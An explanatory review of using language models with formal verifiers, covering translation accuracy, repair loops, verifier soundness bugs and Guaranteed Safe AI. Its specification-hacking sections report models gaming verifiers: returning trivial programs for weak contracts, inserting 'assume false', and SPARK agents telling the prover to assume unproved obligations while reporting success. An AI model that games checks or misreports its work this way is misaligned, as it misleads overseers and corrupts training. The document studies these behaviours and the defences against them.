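Vaccarino and colleagues compared DRAGO with repair based on the model's own criticism, using five benchmarks and four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B). Repair from self-criticism broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct translations (11.8%), while DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). On average, DRAGO's final accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the first translations and 8.7 points higher than the final accuracy with self-criticism.

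For the logic and constraint problems, "correct" means only that the solver's answer was right, which can happen with an unfaithful specification. For the planning problems, the researchers compared the specification itself with a reference.

The checks and the acceptance rule each contributed. The clearest case is Claude Haiku 4.5 on ProverQA-hard, a set of 500 logic problems:

| Method | Correct answers |
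|---|---|
| First translation | 77.1% |
| Model's criticism, every revision kept | 74.4% |
| Model's criticism with DRAGO's acceptance rule | 71.4% |
| DRAGO's checks, every revision kept | 77.0% |
| DRAGO's checks and acceptance rule | 89.4% |

Here the checks didn't help without the rule, because the revisions broke about as many translations as they repaired. The effect was smaller elsewhere. Across all models, dropping the rule lowered scores by 5.1 percentage points on logic problems, 1.8 on constraint problems and 0.9 on planning problems. Adding the rule to the model's own criticism raised scores by only 1.1 points on average, so the quality of the diagnosis mattered more than the rule.

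On logic problems, the rule also relies on the language model. If a revision changes the answer from "uncertain" to "true" or "false", DRAGO usually has the model translate the problem again from scratch and keeps the change only if the new translation gives the same answer as the revision. Part of the gain on these problems may come from this second translation.

Translating each problem three times from scratch helped less than DRAGO did. For the two Claude models on logic problems, the first translation was correct 78.6% of the time and at least one of the three was correct 81.3% of the time, while DRAGO reached 88.8%. Three attempts would have produced a much larger gain if their errors were independent, but the models tended to repeat the same mistake. With Sonnet on ProverQA-hard, the three translations led to different answers on only 7 of the 500 problems.

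### Repairing a model of the system

In *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies the properties to check and states whether each should hold. One language model, o3-mini, plans a formal description of the system, and another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes it. A model checker called PAT tests the properties, and any result that differs from the user's expectation starts a repair.

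One example describes a car with an owner, a key, a door and an engine. The user expects that the car can never drive without the owner inside. PAT found a sequence in which the owner gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and the car then drives off. The repair prompt pointed to the action "start driving", because it came last in the sequence, and suggested tightening its condition to require that the owner is in the car.

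The first descriptions met every expectation for 30 of 40 systems (75%). After up to five rounds of repair, the descriptions did so for all 40. The same properties were used both to guide the repairs and to measure success, so the 100% does not show that the descriptions are right in other respects.

Whether such a repair is legitimate depends on the purpose of the description. If the description is a design for a car yet to be built, the stricter condition improves the design. If it describes an existing car, the repair may remove a real danger from the description but not from the car, and a proof based on that description would then not apply to the car.

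Zuo and colleagues also tested the interface with 20 people who had studied computer science, most of them new to PAT. Half used PAT-Agent, and the other half could use any other tool, including language models. The PAT-Agent group wrote 99.6% of the properties correctly, compared with 75.0% in the other group. Their systems gave the expected verdict on 96.9% of the reference properties, compared with 66.3%. Both groups received clear written requirements, so the study did not test whether the tool helps people notice a missing requirement.

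### How accurately models translate from English

Published figures for translation accuracy vary widely, and readers can easily mistake old ones for current limits. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of research since 2022, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

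Newer models do far better on Planetarium, the PDDL benchmark that Vaccarino and colleagues used. Each model had to write the objects, starting state and goal of a planning problem, while the description of the actions was fixed. But 58 of the 300 sampled problems had faulty English texts. Where a text should have given a robot's position, it stated that the robot was at "tile robot1", which is the robot's own name. The texts also reversed the positions of neighbouring tiles. No model translated any of these 58 problems correctly, so the fairer measure leaves them out:

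| Model | Correct on all 300 problems | Correct on the 242 sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2% | 75.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 15.2% | 18.8% |

These results are from first attempts, without repair. Sonnet's near-perfect score is for three simple domains, whose template-generated texts leave much less room for interpretation than a person's request would. The same faults affect 3,086 of the benchmark's 6,172 problems in the tile-painting domain.

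Specifications for programs look much harder to write. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote specifications for the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval, using the language of the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). Success rates ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

A specification counted as a success only if it accepted every correct example (about 756 per task) and rejected all ten wrong ones. One task is to sort the elements at every third position of a list and leave the others in place. A specification that doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input would allow zeros at every third position, and a suitable wrong example would expose this omission.

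A language model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts each correct example, and a failed proof counted against the specification. The researchers ran the same test on 164 specifications that experts had written and reviewed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, again the best model, this time at proving, completed the proofs for only 50 of them (30.5%). Gemini's own specifications scored nearly the same, 28.0%, so their low score may reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

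## Passing the verifier without doing the task

A specification with a gap in it does no harm as long as the program behind it does the job. The trouble starts when a model finds the gap. Specification hacking means gaining a verifier's acceptance through a weak, leaky or altered specification without doing the intended task. It requires no intent to deceive, since any search or training that favours accepted programs can lead to it. It takes three main forms:

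- **Weak specification.** The given specification is too weak, and a program that does not do the task satisfies it.
- **Leaked answer.** The specification contains a definition of the result that the program can simply call or copy.
- **Altered question.** The model changes the specification, or adds a statement that makes the verifier assume what it should prove.

The verifier works correctly in every case, because the program does meet the specification in the file. Tan therefore adds two requirements for success: the program must leave the specification unchanged and contain no forbidden constructs. The hack rate is the share of accepted programs that fail this stricter test. Programs that exploit a weak specification or a leaked answer do not count as hacks, because they meet both requirements.

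### Two Dafny tasks that a model exploited

Before the four-attempt experiment, Tan trained a smaller Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs in a single attempt. The tasks were translated into Dafny from APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each had an English description, a contract and an empty method body to fill in.

One task, "Cowbell Packing", has three inputs: two numbers and a list. The contract requires the inputs to be valid, but its only postcondition is

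`ensures result >= 0`

The trained model's complete solution was

`result := 0;`

Dafny accepts this because 0 is at least 0. The program ignores all three inputs.

In another task, "Farm-area", the contract requires the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The same file defines that function as a·b − a − b + 1, and the model's solution was

`result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`

This program returns the right number, so it would satisfy a user who only wanted the farm's area. But it harms training and measurement, because the model earns full reward without having to solve the problem. Forbidding the call would not have changed much, since the model could have copied the one-line formula.

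### The training curve

The reward in this experiment was 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 for anything else. A program that changed the contract or used a known way of switching off the proof also received 0. The reward therefore gave the model little incentive to change the contract, but it did not discourage the model from exploiting weak or leaky contracts.

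The table gives the average reward on held-out tasks, for this run and for a later one on filtered tasks:

| Run | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

The best reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the held-out programs passed verification, depending on how many of the others compiled. Tan inspected the outputs logged at every checkpoint for five held-out tasks. The accepted programs were mostly very short, and during training they settled into a few repeated templates. Five tasks were too few to show how much of the gain came from exploiting the contracts.

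Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract expressed the English description, and for how much of the answer it leaked. The filter kept 1,149 tasks rated reasonably faithful, not trivial and low in leakage. It kept 196 of the 677 tasks from APPS, compared with 294 of the 443 from DafnyBench. Some rejected tasks may have had good contracts but been too easy.

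On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so the model was not just memorising them. The thesis's abstract presents the final held-out reward as a pass rate of 9.7%, but a model whose programs always compiled and never passed verification would earn 0.1. The true pass rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to 9.7%.

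The gap between the two runs does not measure how much hacking occurred in the first, because the filtered run also used a wider range of sources, left out easy tasks and required a different output format. Each of these changes could have lowered the reward.

### Why persistence makes it worse

Suppose a task is beyond the model, so that no attempt will be correct, but each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that the verifier accepts. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is accepted is

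1 − (1 − 0.02)ᴺ

The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. It is 18% with 10 attempts and 87% with 100. This is the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* with the chance of a correct attempt set to zero. More than four in five accepted programs were right in the earlier example, where 10% of attempts were correct, but here every accepted program is wrong. A loop that stops at the first acceptance would return a wrong program as a success.

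The 64% figure applies when every task has the same 2% chance. If some contracts have an obvious gap and others have none, the average over many tasks is lower, for the same reason that variation in difficulty lowers the success rate of honest retries.

Persistence also makes a late success less trustworthy than an early one. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, and the verifier accepts 2% of all wrong attempts:

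| First accepted attempt | Chance that the accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1st | 15% |
| 10th | 45% |
| 20th | 88% |

By the twentieth attempt, the model has solved nearly all the tasks it can solve, so it can't do most of those that remain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a general version of this and reports the same trend in data on mathematical reasoning. Late successes are therefore more likely to have passed the verifier without doing the task, and a user with limited time should check them first.

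Training adds a further problem, because the 2% does not stay at 2%. Tan's training method, like that of Ma and colleagues, favours programs that earn more than the average for the same task. With eight programs per task, the size of the effect on each one depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one program exploits the contract and earns 1 while the other seven earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The exploit then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has one of about −0.4. If all eight had earned 0, the model would have learned nothing from them, so on a task it can't solve, it may learn only from exploits.

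*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a setting where the true quality of every answer could be computed. A language model had to name the features of a request that led an access-control program to allow or block it. One automatic checker was too lenient because it rewarded any list of features that was sufficient to determine the decision, even if the list also included irrelevant features.

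After training against this checker, the model scored 0.940 by the checker's measure, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact measure instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In one answer late in training, the model named eight features when only three determined the decision. In all ten replication runs, the final true score was lower after training against the lenient checker than after training against the exact measure, although the size of the gap varied. The checker's fault resembles that of a postcondition that permits too much, though the checker was not a formal verifier.

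### Freezing the question

Changing the given specification is the easiest form of specification hacking to prevent, because the submitted version can be compared with the original. For Dafny, Tan compared the text of every precondition and postcondition with the original, ignoring differences in spacing. Ma and colleagues compared the parsed content of each clause, so a submission can reorder independent clauses or edit comments. A submission fails if it weakens a postcondition, strengthens a precondition, drops a clause, narrows a type or deletes a condition needed to prove termination.

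Lean needs the same protection. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which presents a large model trained to write Lean proofs, compares the syntax tree of the submitted theorem with that of the original. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the agents may write only the proof and must leave every byte around it unchanged.

Even with an unchanged specification, a program can pass the verifier without being proved correct, because most verification languages let a programmer postpone a proof. In Dafny, every proof obligation after `assume false` on the same path holds automatically, because anything follows from a falsehood. The attribute `{:verify false}` turns off verification for part of the program. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a user can also declare the desired result as an axiom.

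These placeholders are useful while a proof is being written, but a model can leave them in the finished version. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an audit of 44 Lean proofs that had compiled rejected 19 for relying on one.

*AXLE* (2026) describes a set of online tools for Lean that check separately whether code compiles and whether it is a valid proof. The proof checker rejects placeholders, changed theorems and any axiom other than three standard ones. For speed, it assumes that every definition went through Lean's normal checking process. Lean also lets programs add definitions without that check, so a proof that does this could get past the tool. Slower checkers such as SafeVerify are stricter.

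Ma and colleagues' audit has a similar limit. It compares specifications with a known original, but it searches for forbidden constructs from a list and can miss any that are not on it. It also permits constructs that were already in the program the task supplied.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions in the DafnyBench runs failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. Some of these failures were careless rather than evasive. In one case, the model was supposed to add only annotations but rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop. By the end of training, the failure rate for the largest model was close to zero. That rate counts only violations the audit can detect, so there may have been others.

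### A score that ranks an honest failure above a dishonest pass

Detecting a dishonest pass is only half of the problem in training, because the reward also has to make cheating less attractive than an honest failure. Tan's first reward gave 0 for cheating, the same as for a program that did not compile. Ma and colleagues deduct points instead. Their score is

s = Ω − 1·[specification altered] − 3·[proof check failed] + 2·[verified and passed the audit]

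Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ω, the obligation ratio, is the weighted share of proof obligations that the submission meets. The proof check searches for forbidden constructs.

Four submissions from the published logs show how the score works:

| Submission | Dafny's verdict | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof | Accepted | 1.0 + 2 | 3.0 |
| Honest partial proof | Rejected | 0.6 | 0.6 |
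| Nearly empty program without the original contract | Accepted | 0.4 − 1 | −0.6 |
| Program with `assume false` | Accepted | 1.0 − 1 − 3 | −3.0 |

Dafny accepted three of the four, but only one of those was a solution. The honest partial proof ranks above both dishonest passes.

The formula printed in the paper withholds the bonus only when the proof check fails. It would give the nearly empty program a score of 0.4 − 1 + 2 = 1.4, which is higher than the honest partial proof's score. The paper's explanation and the logs show that altering the specification also forfeits the bonus, so the version above includes that condition.

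The first three submissions come from one episode, in which the model had to add annotations to a method that removes odd numbers from an array. The partial proof lacked an invariant stating that every even number seen so far was in the output. On its next turn, the model submitted the nearly empty program, which Dafny accepted because there was almost nothing left to prove. The audit listed the missing parts, and the model then restored the original and added the invariant.

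The fourth submission responded to an impossible task. For any natural numbers x and y with y − x > 2, a method had to return a natural number z such that x < z² < y. No such z exists when x is 4 and y is 8. The model worked this out, explained the problem in a comment, and inserted `assume false`. It also left out a method that the task required it to keep, and lost the additional point for that. After the rejection, it considered whether a differently worded assumption would be allowed, but ran out of space before submitting again.

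An agent that never submits anything receives −1.5, which is better only than the score for a failed proof check. A submission that alters the specification scores higher, between −1 and 0, although Ma and colleagues describe not submitting as better than any dishonest attempt.

The penalties have another gap. Each episode keeps only its best submission, so the −0.6 had no effect on the final score of 3.0. This lets the model explore freely, but it also lets an agent with one honest submission test the limits of the audit without lowering its score.

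On an impossible task, the agent could not earn the bonus honestly, and it had no action for reporting a faulty contract. The agents in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* can return a theorem with a reason if they believe it is false. Without such an option, a capable model may well cheat. Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the description, though those tasks used ordinary tests instead of a formal verifier.

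### Penalising empty contracts

Freezing the specification doesn't work when the model's task is to write it. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write contracts and annotations for finished Dafny programs. The reward has four parts: 0.05 for output that contains a Dafny program, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it passes verification, and up to 0.50 for a specification that rules out wrong results.

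Without a safeguard, a model could write `ensures true`, which every program satisfies, and get 0.50 from the first three parts, while a meaningful contract that compiled but failed verification would get only 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives zero to plainly vacuous contracts, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. It also gives zero if the model changes the program's code or adds an `assume` statement.

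Many contracts are weak but not vacuous, and the last part of the reward addresses these. Before training, the researchers run each program on sample inputs and replace the real outputs with wrong ones. A good contract should reject the resulting input-output pairs.

One example is a method that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak contract covers only nonempty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A stronger one covers all arrays and also requires the result to be an element of the array if the array is not empty:

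| Array | Wrong result | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The weak contract rejects one pair in four and gets a reward of 0.50 + 0.50 × ¼ = 0.625. The stronger one rejects three of the four and gets 0.875. Also requiring that an empty array gives −1 would raise the reward to 1.

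On longer programs not used in training, this method nearly doubled the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's outputs that passed verification, to 10.4%. The model's contracts rejected an average of 24.3% of wrong results, up from 18.2%, but both the pass rate and the rejection rate remain low.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in experiments with a smaller model. Without the wrong results, the contracts became weaker, and the share of wrong results they rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for passing verification, that share rose to 29.4%, but fewer outputs passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The reward needs both parts, because a contract that no output can satisfy would reject every wrong result. The experiment did not remove the zero reward for vacuous contracts, so its effect is unknown.

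The tests cover only the wrong results someone thought to include, about 12 per program. Their standard of correctness is the existing code, so they would also reward a contract that accurately describes a bug.

### Which faults the checks catch

| Check | Weak specification | Leaked answer | Altered specification | Assumed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the original specification | No | No | Yes | No |
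| Search for assumptions and extra axioms | No | No | No | Yes, if the construct is on the list |
| Penalty for vacuous contracts | Only in the extreme case | No | Only if the new contract is vacuous | No |
| Tests with wrong results | Yes, if a test hits the gap | No | Yes, if a test hits the gap | No |
| Rating tasks before training | Yes, if the rater notices | Yes, if the rater notices | No | No |

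Even the strictest checks can miss a lot, as the two Dafny tasks show. The program that returns 0 for "Cowbell Packing" would earn the full 3.0 under Ma and colleagues' score, because it leaves the contract unchanged, assumes nothing and meets every obligation. A vacuity test like VerusEval's would not flag the contract either, because "at least 0" excludes negative results. A test that pairs a valid input with the wrong answer 0 would expose the gap, but writing one requires knowing the right answer.

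The farm program would also score 3.0, and no test of its output could find a fault because the output is correct. To detect the leak, someone has to judge whether the contract gives away the work the task was meant to require.

Freezing the specification also conflicts with repairing it. A robot that may revise an impossible task must be allowed to change some requirements, so only the hard constraints can stay fixed. Every other part of the specification can then be weakened in ways that a comparison would otherwise catch.

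A frozen theorem with a complete proof may still state the wrong thing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large Lean proof written entirely by language models. Automatic checks confirmed that the proof had no gaps, used only the three standard axioms and matched a separately stored copy of the theorem. They could not establish that the copy expressed the theorem in the original mathematical paper. To check this, the team and one of the original paper's authors read the statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic concepts.

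## Dividing the work between model, verifier and human

A verifier takes more for granted than the specification. For an accepted plan or program to be safe to use, five things have to be right:

| What must be right | Who can supply it | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A person, or a language model working from a person's request | Tests and solvers can find gaps, but only people can judge whether it says what they meant |
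| Environment model | Domain experts, possibly starting from a language model's draft | Experts, by comparing it with how the real system behaves |
| Link between the verified model and the deployed artefact | Compilers, translators and the unverified code around the proved part | Tests of the finished system, or a compiler with its own correctness proof |
| Verifier | Its developers | A second verifier with separate code, or a small checker that goes through the first one's proofs |
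| Rule on who may change what | Whoever runs the loop | Software that the language model cannot alter |

The proposal itself is not in the table, because the verifier checks it.

### Soundness bugs in verifiers

Researchers have found soundness bugs in Z3, Verus, Nagini, Dafny and Lean. In the first three, some of the causes are known in detail.

A deductive verifier accepts an obligation when its solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no case violates the obligation. If a solver wrongly returns "satisfiable", it also gives an example that anyone can test, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes such an error in Z3. The formula requires a set B of numbers from {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and for which B ∪ B has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". Z3's developers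 had recently repaired its reasoning about finite sets but missed the union of a set with itself. The bug does not affect Verus, which never sends Z3 formulas about finite sets.

Verus has faults of its own in the part that translates Rust. It has to forbid certain self-referential data types because they would let Verus prove a contradiction, much as the sentence "this sentence is false" leads to one. Its check misses such a type when the type refers to itself through a Rust feature called an associated type. Verus can then accept a false postcondition in an ordinary program that contains no forbidden constructs.

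Nagini, the verifier behind SWE-Proof and VeriGuard, has had similar translation faults. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) attributes one bug to converting truth values to general objects and back, and another to failing to pass on changes to variables shared by a whole class. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) notes that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof and that both have had soundness bugs. It presents versions of both tools that are proved correct for a subset of the language that includes loops, arrays and recursive methods.

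Philipp addresses solver bugs by making Z3 write out its reasoning step by step, so that small checkers that have been proved correct can check it. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 Rust packages, in about the same time as Verus took to verify the packages. The format for the reasoning steps was built around these packages, so other Verus programs may need steps that it does not cover. The method also cannot catch the associated-type bug, because in that case Z3 correctly solves the query it receives, but the query itself is wrong.

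### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's small core, the kernel, had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account of one. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no placeholder for a missing proof but exploited a kernel bug. Release notes from Lean (2026) attribute the bug to nested data types with an unused parameter, which could get past the kernel's type checks. The developers released a fix within days.

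Another bug came from a shortcut in which the kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found equal and chained them, concluding a = c from a = b and b = c. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the result for a and c depended on which comparisons it had already made. A crafted input could exploit this inconsistency to prove a false statement. August release notes from Lean (2026) credit the discovery to an OpenAI researcher using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits.

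A fault outside the kernel can have the same effect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text.

A second checker reduces the risk. Nanoda, an independent implementation of Lean's kernel, rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug fixed in the same August release. Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit the July bug in Lean and a separate bug in nanoda. Two checkers therefore protect less well against a proposer that searches for faults in both than against accidental errors.

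Even a verifier without bugs would depend on the consistency of its logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains why consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved statement of the form "no input ever leads to a violation" is true. Suppose the logic proves this about a program that breaks the rule on input x after s steps. That run is a finite calculation, so the logic can also prove that the violation happens, and a consistent logic cannot prove both. However, the proof is about a model of how the program runs, and a real machine may behave differently.

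### Failures outside the verified part

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a library that compresses and unpacks files, and proved parts of it in Lean. One main theorem states that unpacking compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. (By itself, the theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library. Claude, Anthropic's model, ran more than 105 million automatically generated tests on a copy without the theorems. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere:

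- **The archive reader**, which nobody had verified, trusts the file size that a ZIP file declares. A file of 156 bytes that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
- **Lean's runtime**, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. Its 64-bit numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, and the program can then write past the end of them.

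More proofs about lean-zip could have prevented the crash in the archive reader but not the runtime fault, because every proof about a compiled Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

Reporting the result to the user can also fail. One of Philipp's proof checkers had a correctness proof, but the proof did not cover the lines that print the result. When Philipp's agents swapped two exit commands as a test, the altered checker still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice between these commands, but a few lines that do the printing are still trusted without proof.

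A checker can also receive the wrong problem. Sundance, a recent solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. If a contradiction existed only among the withdrawn conditions, Sundance reported "unsatisfiable" and produced a valid proof of a different problem. Similarly, the SWE-Proof agents that proved a Nagini program and submitted a failing patch gave the user something other than what the verifier had checked.

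### Enforcing who may change what

Instructions are a weak way to protect a specification. In an earlier paper, *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of Ada with its own deductive verifier, GNATprove. When one agent could not prove some obligations, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp added a rule against this to the agents' instructions. The agents then excluded code from verification in many places, using a setting that is legitimate for parts such as network connections. A complete ban would have blocked the legitimate uses, so a person had to review the exclusions.

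In the later zero-trust project, software enforced the rule. Each specification was frozen after review, and a guard blocked the implementing agents from editing it. An agent that found a specification unworkable could report the conflict with evidence but could not resolve it. The same arrangement would suit the robot with the corridor task, which must be able to report that the task is impossible without choosing which requirement to drop.

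Philipp then tested the guard with deliberate violations. It blocked edits through the agents' editing tools but missed other ways of changing the same files. After repairs, it stopped every violation in the test set. During the tests, an agent doing legitimate clean-up work tried a command that a related guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. The repaired guard still ran under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might succeed. It would be more secure to keep the specification and the guard under an account that the agents cannot use.

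### A person fixes the specification

Ma and colleagues use the strictest division of labour, which leaves the specification to people and everything else to the model. The model can then search freely for code and proofs, because nothing it finds can change the specification.

Someone has to write the specification first, and that work is most worthwhile when the specification serves many tasks. In LLM-Modulo, for example, an expert prepares the description of the actions once per domain. For a single bug fix, writing the contract may take longer than writing the code. People also make mistakes in specifications, and strictly freezing the specification leaves those mistakes in place.

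### The model drafts it and a person approves

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that users rarely start with a complete specification. A request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will pick one reading without asking. Lahiri proposes that the model draft formal statements of the request and consult the user when the request is ambiguous, since only the user knows which reading is right. The statements can range from a few tests to a full contract, depending on how reliable the program has to be.

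TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, does this with tests. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and asks the user whether a particular result is correct. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements.

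The human answers questions only where the candidates differ, so this method needs fewer questions but cannot reveal a misreading that all the candidates share.

Philipp's SPARK project used approval on a larger scale. The agents wrote the contracts, code and proofs, while a human supervisor reviewed the contracts and gave general direction. Three modules required about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model use. One module, which implements the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, took about six hours, compared with six weeks for a junior developer on a similar task. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison illustrative. The proofs for the three modules show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. A contract for the full encryption scheme would have taken longer to write and review.

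### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) extends the idea of a verified program to an AI system acting in the world. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

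Steve Omohundro, who proposed a related approach with Max Tegmark, defended it in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson (2024). Omohundro argues that engineers can design particular systems to be provably safe, even though no program can verify every other program. An untrusted AI could then supply code, hardware designs or control actions together with proofs, and a trusted checker would select which to use.

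When another commenter asked whether this meant proving that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim of starting with the systems an AI might attack or run on, such as software, cryptography and computer hardware. Provable limits on hardware could control how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself.

### Whether the world can be described well enough

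Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. The Perseverance Mars lander's software had a formal guarantee against internal bugs, but not against a broken transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

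Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also lack starting data. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

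One reply is that the proposals address narrower questions. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that proving a DNA synthesizer cannot produce certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the body. The machine's software could compare each order with the list. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones.

Omohundro also replies that physics already has a complete account of everyday matter, and that engineers have tested models of fluids, materials and circuits. One commenter disputes how far this helps, arguing that the approximations linking basic physics to everyday objects are specific to each use and depend on measurements. Another defends Omohundro's claim about physics but says they probably agree with the sceptics about formal verification.

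A proof does not require simulation as precise as Dickson demands. As Yang and colleagues showed for controllers, the environment model only has to include everything that can happen, and it may also include much that cannot. For example, an engineer who does not know how fast a pedestrian will walk can allow for any speed up to a generous limit. However, a very cautious model may leave no useful action that is provably safe.

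That approach fails when nobody can list the possible harms. A commenter gives the example of a program that sends harmless-looking requests to a remote database and triggers an unknown bug. The programmer can prove what the program sends, but proving that it harms no other system would require a description of every other system. If that description assumed that any request could make any server fail, the program would not be allowed to send anything.

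The case for Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore strongest where engineers control the boundary, as with a login system or a limit on a chip, and weakest where the harm passes through bodies, minds or other people's software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise welcomes using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He
 also argues that restricting AI to writing such software would be uncompetitive.

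Better theorem provers weaken the complaint that proofs take too much labour, but they do not resolve Dickson's objection, which concerns the description of the world. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and models have since improved rapidly. By September 2026, Claude had written a full-length proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits contrasts with its own short fake proof. Even if a language model drafts the description of the world, people still have to compare it with the world.

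### What human approval costs

A careful reviewer who needed one minute per line would take 16 minutes to review the median DafnyBench specification of 16 lines and almost two hours to review the median SWE-Proof specification of 117 lines. DafnyBench specifications have a median of one precondition and two postconditions, while SWE-Proof specifications have a median of four preconditions and eight postconditions.

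For SWE-Proof, reading the specification saves little over reading the program, since its Nagini programs average about 146 lines. Its specifications also use project-specific concepts and often cover several interacting functions, so the reviewer has to know the project.

If a loop revises the specification, a person has to review it again after every revision. Showing the reviewer only the changed lines would reduce this work, but a change to one definition can alter the meaning of every clause that uses it. A program can confirm that a revision still implies the hard constraints, so people only have to judge the rest.

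Reviewers also miss faults. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The contract required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repetitions, but it failed to require that the result include every common element. An empty result would therefore always satisfy it.

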